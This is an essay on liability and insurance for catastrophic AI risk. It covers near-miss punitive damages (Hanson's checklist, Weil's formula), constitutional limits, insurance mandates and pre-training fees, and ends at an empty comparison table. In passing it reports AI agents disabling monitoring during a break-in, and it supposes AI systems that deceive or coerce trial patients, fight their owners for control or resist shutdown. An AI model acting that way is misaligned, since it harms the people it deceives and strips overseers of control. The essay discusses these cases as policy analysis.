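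METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low at that time. Zinner reports that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a speed-up of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

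Forecasters disagree about what comes next. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Ege Erdil, who published an essay in 2024 on whom to hold liable, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Patel gave a separate forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports Paul Christiano's forecast in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

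| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano | One-in-three chance, within a year, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nothing slows development |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | 10% to 20% chance, within three years, that AI research speeds itself up explosively; full automation most likely around 2040 |

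Erdil doubts that better AI could keep speeding up research when computing power and data are roughly fixed, because the evidence seems too weak to make that likely. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research, with slightly better than even odds that this happens in 2027, and expects progress to accelerate afterwards.

### What the pace implies about the order of harms

METR's measurements of how well AI systems do tasks that mostly have clear answers don't show how much harm a system could cause, or whether it would fail in a small way first. Anthropic's progress doubled in the same year as the break-ins, so rapid progress doesn't rule out early harms that a developer can afford. Hacking by AI agents has already caused such harms. But none of the break-ins involved a pathogen or a system that had waited until it could take over, so they gave little warning about either.

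A faster pace shortens the time between a harm a developer can pay for and one it can't. Suppose that at the old pace, AI systems would have taken two years to go from causing the first kind of harm to causing the second. At twice the pace, they would take one. The copyright claim that authors brought against Anthropic settled in about a year, so a similar case might end just before the larger harm. The social media cases took about three and a half years to reach a verdict. At the doubled pace, AI would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in seven years.

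Even Erdil's forecast leaves a 10% to 20% chance of explosive progress within three years, which is high enough that lawmakers shouldn't count on having time for test cases. They also may not recognise a fast takeoff when it starts. Anthropic, which has the best view of its own research, admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

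## Setting damages for near misses

A developer that couldn't pay the damages for a catastrophe might still be able to pay damages for risking one. Suppose an AI system has a small chance of killing everyone but instead injures a few hundred people. Those people can sue for their injuries, and a court could add a sum for the deaths that might have happened. A developer that expected to pay this sum would have a financial reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The scheme works only if a near miss is reasonably likely to come before the catastrophe. It also requires someone to decide how large the sum should be.

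### Multiplying damages when some harms escape liability

The idea grew out of a rule for ordinary wrongdoers who sometimes get away with it. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. Suppose each leak from a factory does $1 million of harm, but victims trace only one leak in four. Whenever the factory loses a case, it should pay $4 million, of which $1 million is compensation and $3 million is punitive damages. On average, it then pays $4 million for every four leaks, which equals the harm they cause.

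This calculation barely depends on blame. A careful factory whose leaks are hard to trace should pay more for each leak traced to it than a careless factory whose leaks victims always trace. Calandrillo (2012) likewise finds no economic justification for requiring morally reprehensible conduct before a court can award punitive damages.

No damages multiplier is large enough for extinction, because the chance that the developer will have to pay is zero. Weil proposes adding a charge for extinction risk to the damages for a near miss, a different harm that victims can sue over. The charge needed is the expected harm from the catastrophe divided by the chance of a near miss.

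*On the consideration of potential harm in the award of punitive damages* (Bhole and Wagner, 2009) describes the received view that punitive damages should not depend on harm that might have happened, although several studies find that juries and courts do consider it. An injurer that pays in full whenever the worse accident happens would pay twice for the same risk if it also paid when that accident didn't happen. Bhole and Wagner find that potential harm should count if the punitive damages multiplier falls as the actual harm rises. AI catastrophes resemble an extreme version of that case, since a developer pays in full for small harms and almost nothing for the largest.

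### Hanson's checklist

Hanson wanted a rule that did not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk of doom. In *Foom Liability*, damages rise with the number of features that an accident shares with the feared takeover:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the damages the developer owes, and H is the harm the victims suffered. Lawmakers would choose M, a sum of money above zero, and F, a number above one. N is how many of these eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

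- The system was improving itself.
- It was acting as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole property that did not belong to its owner.

Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3 and the victims suffered $10 million of harm. If none of the conditions applied, the developer would owe $11 million. If four applied, it would owe 81 times as much, or $891 million, and if all eight applied, about $72 billion. M is meant to make a close call expensive even if it hurt almost nobody. With all eight conditions and no harm at all, the developer would still owe $6.6 billion.

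The result is very sensitive to F. Raising F from 2 to 5.4 would raise the cost of the accident with all eight conditions from $2.8 billion to about $8 trillion. Hanson does not say how to choose F, only that people who accepted the general policy could argue about the numbers later.

They would also argue about N. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents could do many kinds of task and copied private code, so three conditions seem to apply. OpenAI did not yet have its current monitoring software, which might count as negligent monitoring. The company also reported that agents had disabled monitoring, which a jury could treat as deception, a fight for control, both or neither. If the harm were $10 million, damages would be $297 million with three conditions and $8 billion with six.

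### Weil's formula

Weil tries to calculate the risk itself. The main example is an AI system that has trouble honestly recruiting patients for a clinical trial of a risky new drug, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. Several hundred of them fall ill and sue. Since the company deployed the system, it presumably expected the system to behave, but it could not have been sure that any failure would be this mild.

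Suppose training and deploying the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, the expected harm is again $80 billion. Lesser catastrophes add little. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people would add $1 billion.

Weil's formula divides this sum among the people who sue:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- **S** is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
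- **N** is the total expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, here $80 billion. (Hanson's N is a count of conditions and has nothing to do with it.)
- **CP** is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total expected harm for which victims could collect damages.
- **EP** is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It measures how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk.
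- **EA** is the average of these elasticities across all the harms for which victims could collect.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of extinction, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Suppose half of CT comes from deceiving patients, with an elasticity of 1, and half comes from miscalculating doses, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. The deception cases would account for about $67 billion of the $80 billion, and the dosing cases for about $13 billion. A developer would therefore have more to fear from deception, which looks more like the start of a takeover. The average must weight each harm by its expected size for the shares to add up to N.

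N should reflect what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system. Weil warns jurors against simply revising that estimate after the accident. The accident makes it more likely that the system was badly flawed, but less likely that it will cause a catastrophe, because the developer will probably withdraw it. In the AXRP interview, Weil adds that the way a system failed can still show what its developer should have known.

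Weil suggests that independent evaluators estimate N by examining particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it and the chance that it would do so if it could. If the first is 1% and the second is one in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe by that route is one in a million. The total expected harm from the routes examined is a minimum for N, because the evaluators may have missed some. They could also consider warning signs such as resistance to shutdown and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

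### Why rarer near misses need larger awards

The formula gives very different answers depending on whether CT means the harm a developer should have expected or the harm that happened. Suppose the trial injures 400 patients, who lose $250,000 each, or $100 million in total. When the company deployed the system, there was a 10% chance of this and no chance of any other harm for which anyone could sue. If CT means expected harm, it is $10 million. Each patient's loss is 2.5% of that, so each receives 2.5% of $80 billion, or $2 billion, and all 400 together receive $800 billion. The developer had a 10% chance of paying this amount, so its expected payment was $80 billion, equal to the expected harm the damages are meant to cover.

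Weil defines CT as expected harm but describes estimating it as working out how much harm the system has actually done. If courts used actual harm, CT would be $100 million, each patient would receive $200 million, and the total would be only $80 billion. The developer's expected payment would be $8 billion, a tenth of what it should be. Actual harm gives the right answer only if a near miss was certain to happen, so courts should use expected harm.

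The required award grows quickly as near misses become less likely. The table shows this for the same $80 billion of expected harm and a developer that can pay $250 billion, roughly the cash Anthropic had after its share sales.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Amount the developer can pay | Developer's expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
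| 50% | $160 billion | $160 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $250 billion | $25 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $250 billion | $2.5 billion |

This developer can pay the full award only if the chance of a near miss is at least 32%. Below that, it is judgment-proof for the near miss too.

A larger risk of extinction causes the same problem. If the system's chance of killing everyone is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, the expected harm is $8 trillion. No developer could pay that, even if a near miss were certain and the award therefore did not have to exceed the expected harm. A developer with $250 billion can pay the full charge only for risks of up to about three in a million. One with $2 trillion, about as much as the largest technology groups might manage, could pay it for risks of up to one in 40,000. The AI systems that people worry about most probably pose risks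 too large for the formula to work exactly.

An award that bankrupts a developer can still deter it. Suppose a developer has $250 billion, the risk of extinction is one in 10,000, and the chance of a near miss is 10%. The developer then expects to lose $25 billion. Without damages for near misses, it would expect to pay nothing for the extinction risk. But the $25 billion gives it a reason to prevent near misses, not extinction. If it halved the risk of extinction but not the chance of a near miss, the award would fall from $80 trillion to $40 trillion, and a near miss would still bankrupt the developer.

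### Removing the small harms and leaving the large risk

A developer might prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the clinical trial, it could install a filter that blocks coercive messages to patients. That would be cheaper than making the system honest, but it might still deceive people in ways the filter didn't cover. Weil told AXRP that this was a real concern and called it a "Goodharting problem", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

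Weil's formula offers some protection. Suppose the filter cuts the chance of injuring patients from 10% to 5% but leaves the risk of extinction unchanged. CT falls by half, so the award for an accident doubles from $800 billion to $1.6 trillion. The developer's expected punitive damages stay at $80 billion, and only lowering N can reduce them. Weil acknowledges that the protection fails if the developer eliminates the small harms altogether, because there is then no case in which a court could award punitive damages.

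The formula also fails, much sooner, if the developer can't pay the larger award. A developer with $250 billion would lose everything in either case. Halving the chance of an accident would cut the developer's expected loss from $25 billion to $12.5 billion, so the filter would be an excellent investment even though the risk of extinction would not change.

Weil has also said that courts should award these damages only if the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk. The formula does not enforce this condition, because it uses only the ratio of EP to EA. If precautions against every small harm had almost no effect on the risk of extinction, with an elasticity of 0.01 in each case, the ratio would still be 1 and plaintiffs would still receive the full award. Courts would therefore need a separate test for the condition. Applying it strictly would spare developers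 from paying for unrelated accidents, but they would also pay nothing for the extinction risk whenever a cheap filter could have prevented the small harm without reducing that risk.

Hanson's checklist offers less protection of this kind because its damages do not rise when accidents become rarer. A filter that halved the number of accidents would halve the developer's expected damages. The checklist does reward developers for removing dangerous features. If F is 3, stopping a system from deceiving people would cut the damages for an accident by two-thirds.

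### Choosing between a checklist and an estimate

Weil says that Hanson wanted the checklist to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but doubts that it would. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, as the Hugging Face example shows. Weil also finds the formula arbitrary, since it gives all eight conditions the same weight and tracks the size of the risk only loosely. Weil would rather estimate the risk directly, even if the estimate is rough.

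As a compromise, Filan, the interviewer, suggested that researchers spend a year designing a simple formula that approximates Weil's but leaves juries little to decide. Weil thought such a formula would be very useful if its inputs were easy to estimate, but doubted that anyone yet knew enough to write one. An expert witness could present the formula in court, but the jury could ignore it unless a legislature required juries to use it.

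Juries can apply Hanson's checklist without agreeing on the chance of extinction, an advantage that Weil's criticism does not address. Experts on AI disagree about that chance by far more than a factor of 100. Under Weil's formula, if a near miss had been certain, one expert witness's estimate of one in a million would lead to damages of $80 billion, and another's estimate of one in 10,000 would lead to $8 trillion. Two juries counting Hanson's conditions might also disagree, but each extra condition would only triple the award. A developer could probably predict its bill better under Hanson's rule, although the bill might have little to do with the danger.

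### Whether juries could estimate the risk

*The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* (Viscusi, 2000) tested whether 353 jury-eligible people could apply a punitive damages formula to a series of legal cases. Although they had explicit numerical instructions, only a small minority reached the correct amounts. Many abandoned the formula when they heard how much a plaintiff's lawyer wanted or read about awards in similar cases, and instead chose an amount close to those figures. Weil's formula would be harder to use because jurors would also have to estimate most of the inputs.

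Hindsight could also distort the estimate. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system coerced patients may think its developer should have seen a catastrophe coming. Researchers dispute how serious this problem is. Reid Hastie and Viscusi argued that hindsight makes juries poor at setting punitive damages, but Lempert criticises their work in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*.

In the AXRP interview, Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, which is also very hard to measure. Juries would hear from experts on both sides. Their awards would not have to be accurate in every case, because developers respond to what they expect to pay, and random errors would cancel out as long as juries were not biased in one direction.

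Random errors do not cancel out when the developer's money is limited. Suppose the correct award is $200 billion, but juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $380 billion. A developer with $250 billion would pay $20 billion in the first case and only $250 billion in the second, for an average of $135 billion. The juries would therefore undercharge this developer by about a third, even though their awards are correct on average.

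In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts to improvise their estimates, which would vary widely and miss some of the available information. The developer usually knows the most about its system, but in court it would have a strong reason to present the lowest estimate it could defend. Trout would prefer the government to charge developers a fee in advance, based on a survey of experts.

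Trout also doubts that developers would respond to such an indirect signal by taking more care, since good lawyers might be a safer investment. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing an accident that could lead to a $200 billion award, and a $500 million legal team would cut its chance of losing the case from 80% to 60%. The team would save it $4 billion in expected damages. A $500 million safety programme would have to cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 7.5% to save as much. Lawyers can reduce any company's liability, but they are a better investment when the award is larger and the rules are less settled.

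Trout also objects that harms closely related to uninsurable risks may be hard to find. The break-ins of 2026 are plausible candidates, but nobody knows how much the fixes OpenAI and Anthropic made afterwards reduced the risk of catastrophe, which EP depends on.

### Who should receive the money

The clinical trial shows how strange the payments could be. Each patient would receive $250,000 for an injury and $2 billion because everyone else might have died. Hanson added in 2024 that most of the extra money should go to a much broader group than the victims. Weil suggests that legislation could direct part of it to an AI safety fund. Either change would preserve the developer's incentive, because the developer would pay the same total. But victims would need to keep enough of the money to justify hiring the expensive experts needed to prove that the harm could have been far worse.

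Polinsky and Shavell also point out that when a court punishes a corporation, the cost often falls on its shareholders and customers instead of the employees who were to blame. They think this makes punitive damages less effective as punishment. It matters less for deterrence, as long as shareholders who expect to pay can make managers more careful.

### What American law requires

Most near misses would not qualify for punitive damages, because American courts generally require malice or recklessness. Even gross negligence, an extreme failure to take care, typically isn't enough, according to *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*. A company that tested its clinical trial system thoroughly and honestly expected it to work properly would probably owe only compensation.

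Courts could drop this requirement, but Weil sees no way to do so only for AI. They can call AI development abnormally dangerous without changing the law for other industries, whereas a new rule for punitive damages would affect cases of every kind. Trout likewise calls the proposal a major change in legal doctrine. Weil suspects that judges resist the economic argument partly because they see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval. On that view, a large award against a company that took reasonable care would seem unjust.

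Another obstacle is that damages in almost every American state do not include what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Relatives can sue for their own losses, and the estate can sue for any suffering and expenses before death. A court that applied this rule strictly would set N at zero, because a quick and painless extinction would leave no relatives, medical bills or suffering. Weil doubts that a court willing to award damages for extinction risk would apply the rule so strictly, but suggests that legislatures could settle the question by making the value of life recoverable.

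### Constitutional limits on the amount

The US Constitution's Due Process Clause also limits the damages a court can award, but allows some damages for harm that did not happen. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp* (1993), an oil company had used a worthless deed to try to reduce the royalties it owed. The other side lost only $19,000, in legal costs, but the jury added $10 million in punitive damages. The Court upheld the award, which was 526 times the actual loss, and the leading opinion took account of the millions that the scheme might have cost its victims. It cited a state court's example of a man who could owe thousands of dollars in punitive damages for firing a gun into a crowd, even if he broke only a $10 pair of glasses.

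Later decisions were much less favourable. The U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had refused to settle claims against a customer, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. The customer and his wife won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. Utah's highest court had approved the award partly because of testimony that such conduct would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases. Polinsky and Shavell's method of multiplying compensation to offset those odds could have justified damages of $50 billion. The Supreme Court found $145 million excessive. It said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and that the limit could be lower still when the compensation was substantial. It left room for higher ratios when a particularly egregious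 act caused only a small economic loss.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) is an even more direct obstacle to Weil's formula. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages after her husband's death. The Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and that any potential harm it considers must have threatened the plaintiff. Jurors may still treat conduct as more reprehensible if it put many people at risk. But almost all of the $80 billion in Weil's example represents the lives of people who are not suing.

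If courts limited punitive damages to nine times compensation, the 400 patients could receive at most $900 million instead of the $800 billion that the formula requires. They could argue that the limit should be based on the value of their lives, because extinction would have killed them too. At $10 million a life, a ratio of nine to one would allow $90 million each, or $36 billion in all. But a court would probably not treat a one-in-a-million danger as a death that nearly happened, and the threat to each patient's life, discounted for its probability, was worth $10.

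Hanson's rule would quickly reach the same limit. In the example with $10 million of harm, punitive damages would be $89 million, or 8.9 times compensation, if two of the eight conditions applied. The ratio would rise to 88 if four applied and above 7,000 if all eight did.

The permitted ratio could fall further. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, the Supreme Court set a maximum of one to one for maritime cases, based partly on the median ratio in samples of past verdicts. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, argue that the median gives no sound scientific basis for an upper limit, and note that the decision could influence other kinds of cases. At one to one, the patients' punitive damages could not exceed $100 million.

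A statute could give developers fair notice and remove the requirement of malice or recklessness. Courts reviewing punitive damages also compare them with the civil penalties for similar conduct, so a large statutory penalty for dangerous near misses would make a large award easier to defend. In *State Farm*, the most relevant penalty was a $10,000 fine.

The Constitution bars juries from punishing developers for harm to people outside the lawsuit, so a state statute could not authorize it. A state could instead collect the money itself as a civil penalty for creating the risk. But the Constitution also bans excessive fines, and a court might well find an $800 billion penalty excessive for an accident that caused $100 million of harm.

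## Requiring insurance, reserves or shared funds

A court can award damages for a near miss only after it happens, and victims can collect them only if the developer has the money. A legislature could instead require developers to buy insurance, hold reserves or pay into a fund before they train or release a system.

### How a premium can make a developer careful

Suppose a start-up with $1 billion runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss. Expected harm is $200 million a year, but the start-up expects to pay only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve the risk and prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. But it would reduce the start-up's own expected payment by only $5 million a year, so the start-up wouldn't buy it.

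If the law required insurance for the full $20 billion, an insurer that charged just enough to cover expected claims would charge $200 million a year. If it charged only $100 million to a company with the safeguard, the start-up would save $100 million a year in premiums by spending $30 million on the safeguard, whether or not an accident ever happened.

This works only if the insurer can see whether the start-up has the safeguard and charges less when it does. If the premium is $200 million either way, the safeguard saves the start-up nothing. The start-up also loses the $5 million incentive it had without insurance, because the insurer would now pay for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer could restore the $5 million incentive by making the start-up pay the first $1 billion of any loss. It could also inspect the start-up, or refuse to cover it without the safeguard.

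A premium that doesn't vary with a developer's precautions can still discourage it from running a risky system. If the system earned $150 million a year before damages, the uninsured start-up would run it, but a start-up facing a $200 million premium would not.

Insurance also replaces the developer's estimate of the risk with the insurer's. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the most successful developers will probably be those that most underestimate the danger. Liability has little effect on a developer that doesn't expect an accident, but that developer must still pay its premium. Insurers tend to err on the side of caution, because they charge extra when they are uncertain.

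Moral hazard seems to be worse for small risks than for large ones. In studies that Trout collected, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm. Insurers probably try harder when they have more to lose. People in the industry said that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

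### Insurance compared with minimum assets

Instead of requiring insurance, a law could ban a risky activity for any company without enough assets to pay for the harm. Shavell compared the two approaches in 2005. If the start-up had to hold $20 billion of its own, the safeguard would save it $100 million in expected damages, and nobody would need to inspect the company. But the rule would shut out every company that couldn't raise $20 billion, including some whose work was worth the risk. Compulsory insurance would let those companies operate if they paid a premium. Shavell found that full compulsory insurance works best when insurers can observe how careful a company is, and that a minimum asset requirement may work better when they can't.

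A $20 billion asset requirement would change little for the richest developers. Anthropic, for example, already has more than ten times that amount. A rule that set the money aside for victims would at least stop Anthropic's suppliers from claiming it if the company went bankrupt.

Large companies often insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored this (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). A captive that held only its parent's money would work much like a reserve. Trout would accept neither as a substitute for insurance, because both leave the developer to judge its own risk, with no outside insurer to correct its overconfidence or make it slow down.

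### A narrow mandate with a specialised insurer

A badly designed mandate could achieve almost nothing. Trout imagines a law that makes many companies carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers competing for customers and data might charge too little. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves.

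Trout would instead require insurance only from the few most advanced developers, and only for named catastrophes, such as those involving biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and an insurer owned by the developer itself (a captive) would not count.

Nobody would sell such a policy today. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year, and Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The mandate would therefore force someone to create a new insurer. Developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government could make existing insurers form a joint pool. Either would probably be the only seller. A single insurer has more reason to pay for safety research,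 because no competitor can use the results to undercut it. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members.

Two billion dollars is less than 1% of the cash Anthropic had after its share sales, so this mandate would barely increase what victims could collect from the company. The premium might also be small. Activity B in the earlier examples has a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, so a premium that only covered expected claims on $2 billion of cover would be $200,000 a year. If the insurer charged 10% of the maximum payout, the premium would be $200 million, and a developer would spend $50 million on a precaution that halved it. How much the premium encourages precautions therefore depends almost entirely on how much the insurer charges for uncertainty and whether it charges safer developers less.

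The insurer's inspections and conditions could matter more than its prices, but they would also depend on the liability rule. A developer that meets the industry's usual standard of care generally owes nothing under negligence, so an insurer that covered every developer could save money by keeping that standard low. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to prevent accidents to avoid paying for them.

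Trout works for Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund this research.

### The layers of nuclear insurance

In the 1950s American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, which no insurer would sell. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and insurers formed a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. The law channels claims for a nuclear accident to the plant's operator. The money now comes from two layers:

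- **The operator's own insurance** pays the first $500 million.
- **All reactor operators** then pay up to about $166 million for each reactor they own, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, this layer could raise almost $16 billion.

Together the layers provide about $16 billion, which is also the limit on what the operators owe. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if an accident costs more, but has not committed a particular sum. No accident has yet drawn on the second layer.

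Trout wants a similar system for AI, in which developers alone would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law would cap their liability at more than they could pay themselves and require them to insure it. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would produce more care, but the arithmetic for activity B suggests it could. With a $200 billion cap and accurate premiums, a $50 million precaution that halved the risk would lower the developer's premium by only $10 million. The cap would have to be $1 trillion for the precaution to pay for itself.

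*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, outlines a smaller version. As Allen describes it, the first layer would be about $500 million of private money, and an industry-funded pool would add tens of billions, at the low end of that range. Far fewer companies would share the cost than in the nuclear industry. If five developers had to provide $20 billion, each would owe $4 billion.

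Agreeing on what counts as an accident would also be harder for AI than for nuclear power. Allen points out that everyone knows where the reactors are, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses at once. If a law left the definition vague, disputes could last for years, as one did after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. Insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion, arguing that the attack was an act of war. They settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack, which is enough time for 13 generations of AI models if developers release one every six months.

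### Requirements for larger or riskier systems

Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, has suggested requiring $10 billion to $100 billion of cover. Trout expects the insurance market to fail well below $10 billion. If the law accepted only outside insurance, the requirement would therefore act as a ban until someone created a new insurer. Allen gives a precedent from 2012, when the United States cut Iran's oil exports by depriving its tankers of the insurance they needed to dock. If the law also accepted a developer's own money, Anthropic and the large technology groups could already meet the requirement, so it would mostly restrain smaller companies.

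Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer might need little insurance for a simple chatbot but a great deal for a system that could help someone build a biological weapon. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues warn in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024) that claims could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly more than insurers can cover. Insurers would also have to invest in testing AI systems to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

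This requirement could restrain a developer before anything went wrong, if tests revealed the dangerous capability. A developer that couldn't find an insurer could not train or deploy the system. But if a dangerous system passed its tests, its developer would be required to carry too little cover. Anthropic's own checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

Insurance could also make damages for near misses more effective. In the earlier example, a developer with $250 billion could pay the full charge for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction only if a near miss was at least 32% likely. Adding $100 billion of insurance would lower that threshold to 23%. But some states do not allow insurance against punitive damages, so a statute would need to permit it.

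### Making rivals cover a shortfall

Developers' combined wealth is far greater than any single company's. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, its rivals should have to pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on a measure of its riskiness, such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Similarly, when an insurer fails, American states already make other insurers pay its customers' claims.

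Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one of them runs a system with a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion loss. A $1 billion precaution would halve that chance. Under ordinary liability, the precaution would save the developer only $500 million in expected damages, so the developer would not take it. Under Friedman's rule, the other four would also save $500 million each, for a total of $2.5 billion across all five. The other four would therefore have reason to help pay for the precaution or press the developer to take it.

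The rule raises but doesn't remove the limit on what victims can collect. For activity B, the five developers together would expect to pay $50 million a year. The $50 million precaution would save them only $25 million, so they would still reject it.

If the rule covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, together they could pay between $2.3 trillion and $9.2 trillion based on the earlier estimates, or 14% to 57% of a $16 trillion loss. The upper figure is optimistic, because an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of all these companies at once. Governments might also refuse to bankrupt the rest of the industry over one company's accident.

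The rule depends on rivals being willing and able to watch each other. Nuclear power provides some evidence that they can be. Its operators run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. According to Trout, when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the exceptional step of sending them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But American utilities mostly served separate regions, whereas AI developers compete directly for customers and have reason to hide their newest systems from one another. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that developers can agree on safety measures and outside audits.

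Sharing the cost could also create moral hazard. Friedman's simplest solution is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has lost everything it has. Friedman would consider having rivals pay earlier to save a company that was, for example, close to a major advance in safety. That company could have to repay its rivals over time, but it would still lose less than in a bankruptcy.

If the formula for dividing the cost counted only computing power, model size and revenue, a company would not owe less for improving its safety. Trout similarly argues that the American oil spill fund compensates victims but gives oil companies no reason to run their tankers more carefully, because most of its money comes from a fixed tax on each barrel.

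### A fee paid before each training run

Insurance, reserves and shared liability don't account for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. A fee can include that risk if the developer pays it in advance. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, which in the earlier examples meant $80 billion of expected harm. The government would charge the developer $80 billion before the run starts, and a developer that halved the risk would pay $40 billion less. The incentive would exist even if no near miss ever happened, because the government would never need to pay anything out.

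The fee would also restrain developers that can't afford it, because they would have to pay before taking the risk. If the chance of extinction were one in 10,000, the fee would be $8 trillion, which no developer could pay, so none could go ahead. A damages award of that size would bankrupt a developer only after it had taken the risk.

Trout proposes such a fee as part of a compulsory government insurance programme for developers whose training runs exceed a certain size. The government would pay for disasters that private insurers couldn't cover. Trout acknowledges that a national government couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe either, but this wouldn't weaken the incentive the fee had already created.

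To set the fee, officials would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do and survey experts on how likely it was. A question might ask for the chance that a system trained with a given amount of computing power would cause a particular disaster within a given time. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honest answers:

1. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the other experts will answer.
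2. An answer earns more money if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted. If they expected 10% of the group to choose "one in a million" and 20% did, everyone who chose it would do well.
3. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do. Each expert should therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

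Developers would take part because they know the most about their systems, but they would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when the government calculates that developer's fee. Rivals might then exaggerate the danger to raise the fee, so independent experts would need to outnumber developers by a wide margin.

The survey is meant to answer the objection that officials can't tell how much risk a training run adds. It rewards experts for answering honestly, but honest answers can still be wrong. Experts also disagree so much about the risk of extinction that the method for combining their answers could determine whether a developer trained the system.

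The fee must also depend on how careful the developer is. Trout recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it, but a fee based only on that would reward smaller training runs rather than safer ones. Trout makes the same criticism of American nuclear indemnity fees, which depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. The survey would have to cover each developer's precautions. And since the government would pay for the disaster, a developer would have little financial reason to take any precaution that didn't lower its fee. The government could avoid this by charging the fee as an ordinary tax and leaving developers liable.

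Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, which developers tend to underfund because their rivals can use the results. The government would add to developers' own contributions using a formula called quadratic financing:

Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Here c₁ is the first developer's contribution, c₂ is the second's, and so on. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million and nobody else contributed, the government would add nothing. Most of the public money would therefore go to research that several developers found useful.

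### How the designs compare

| Design | Who pays, and when | Largest loss it covers | In a slow takeoff | In a fast takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
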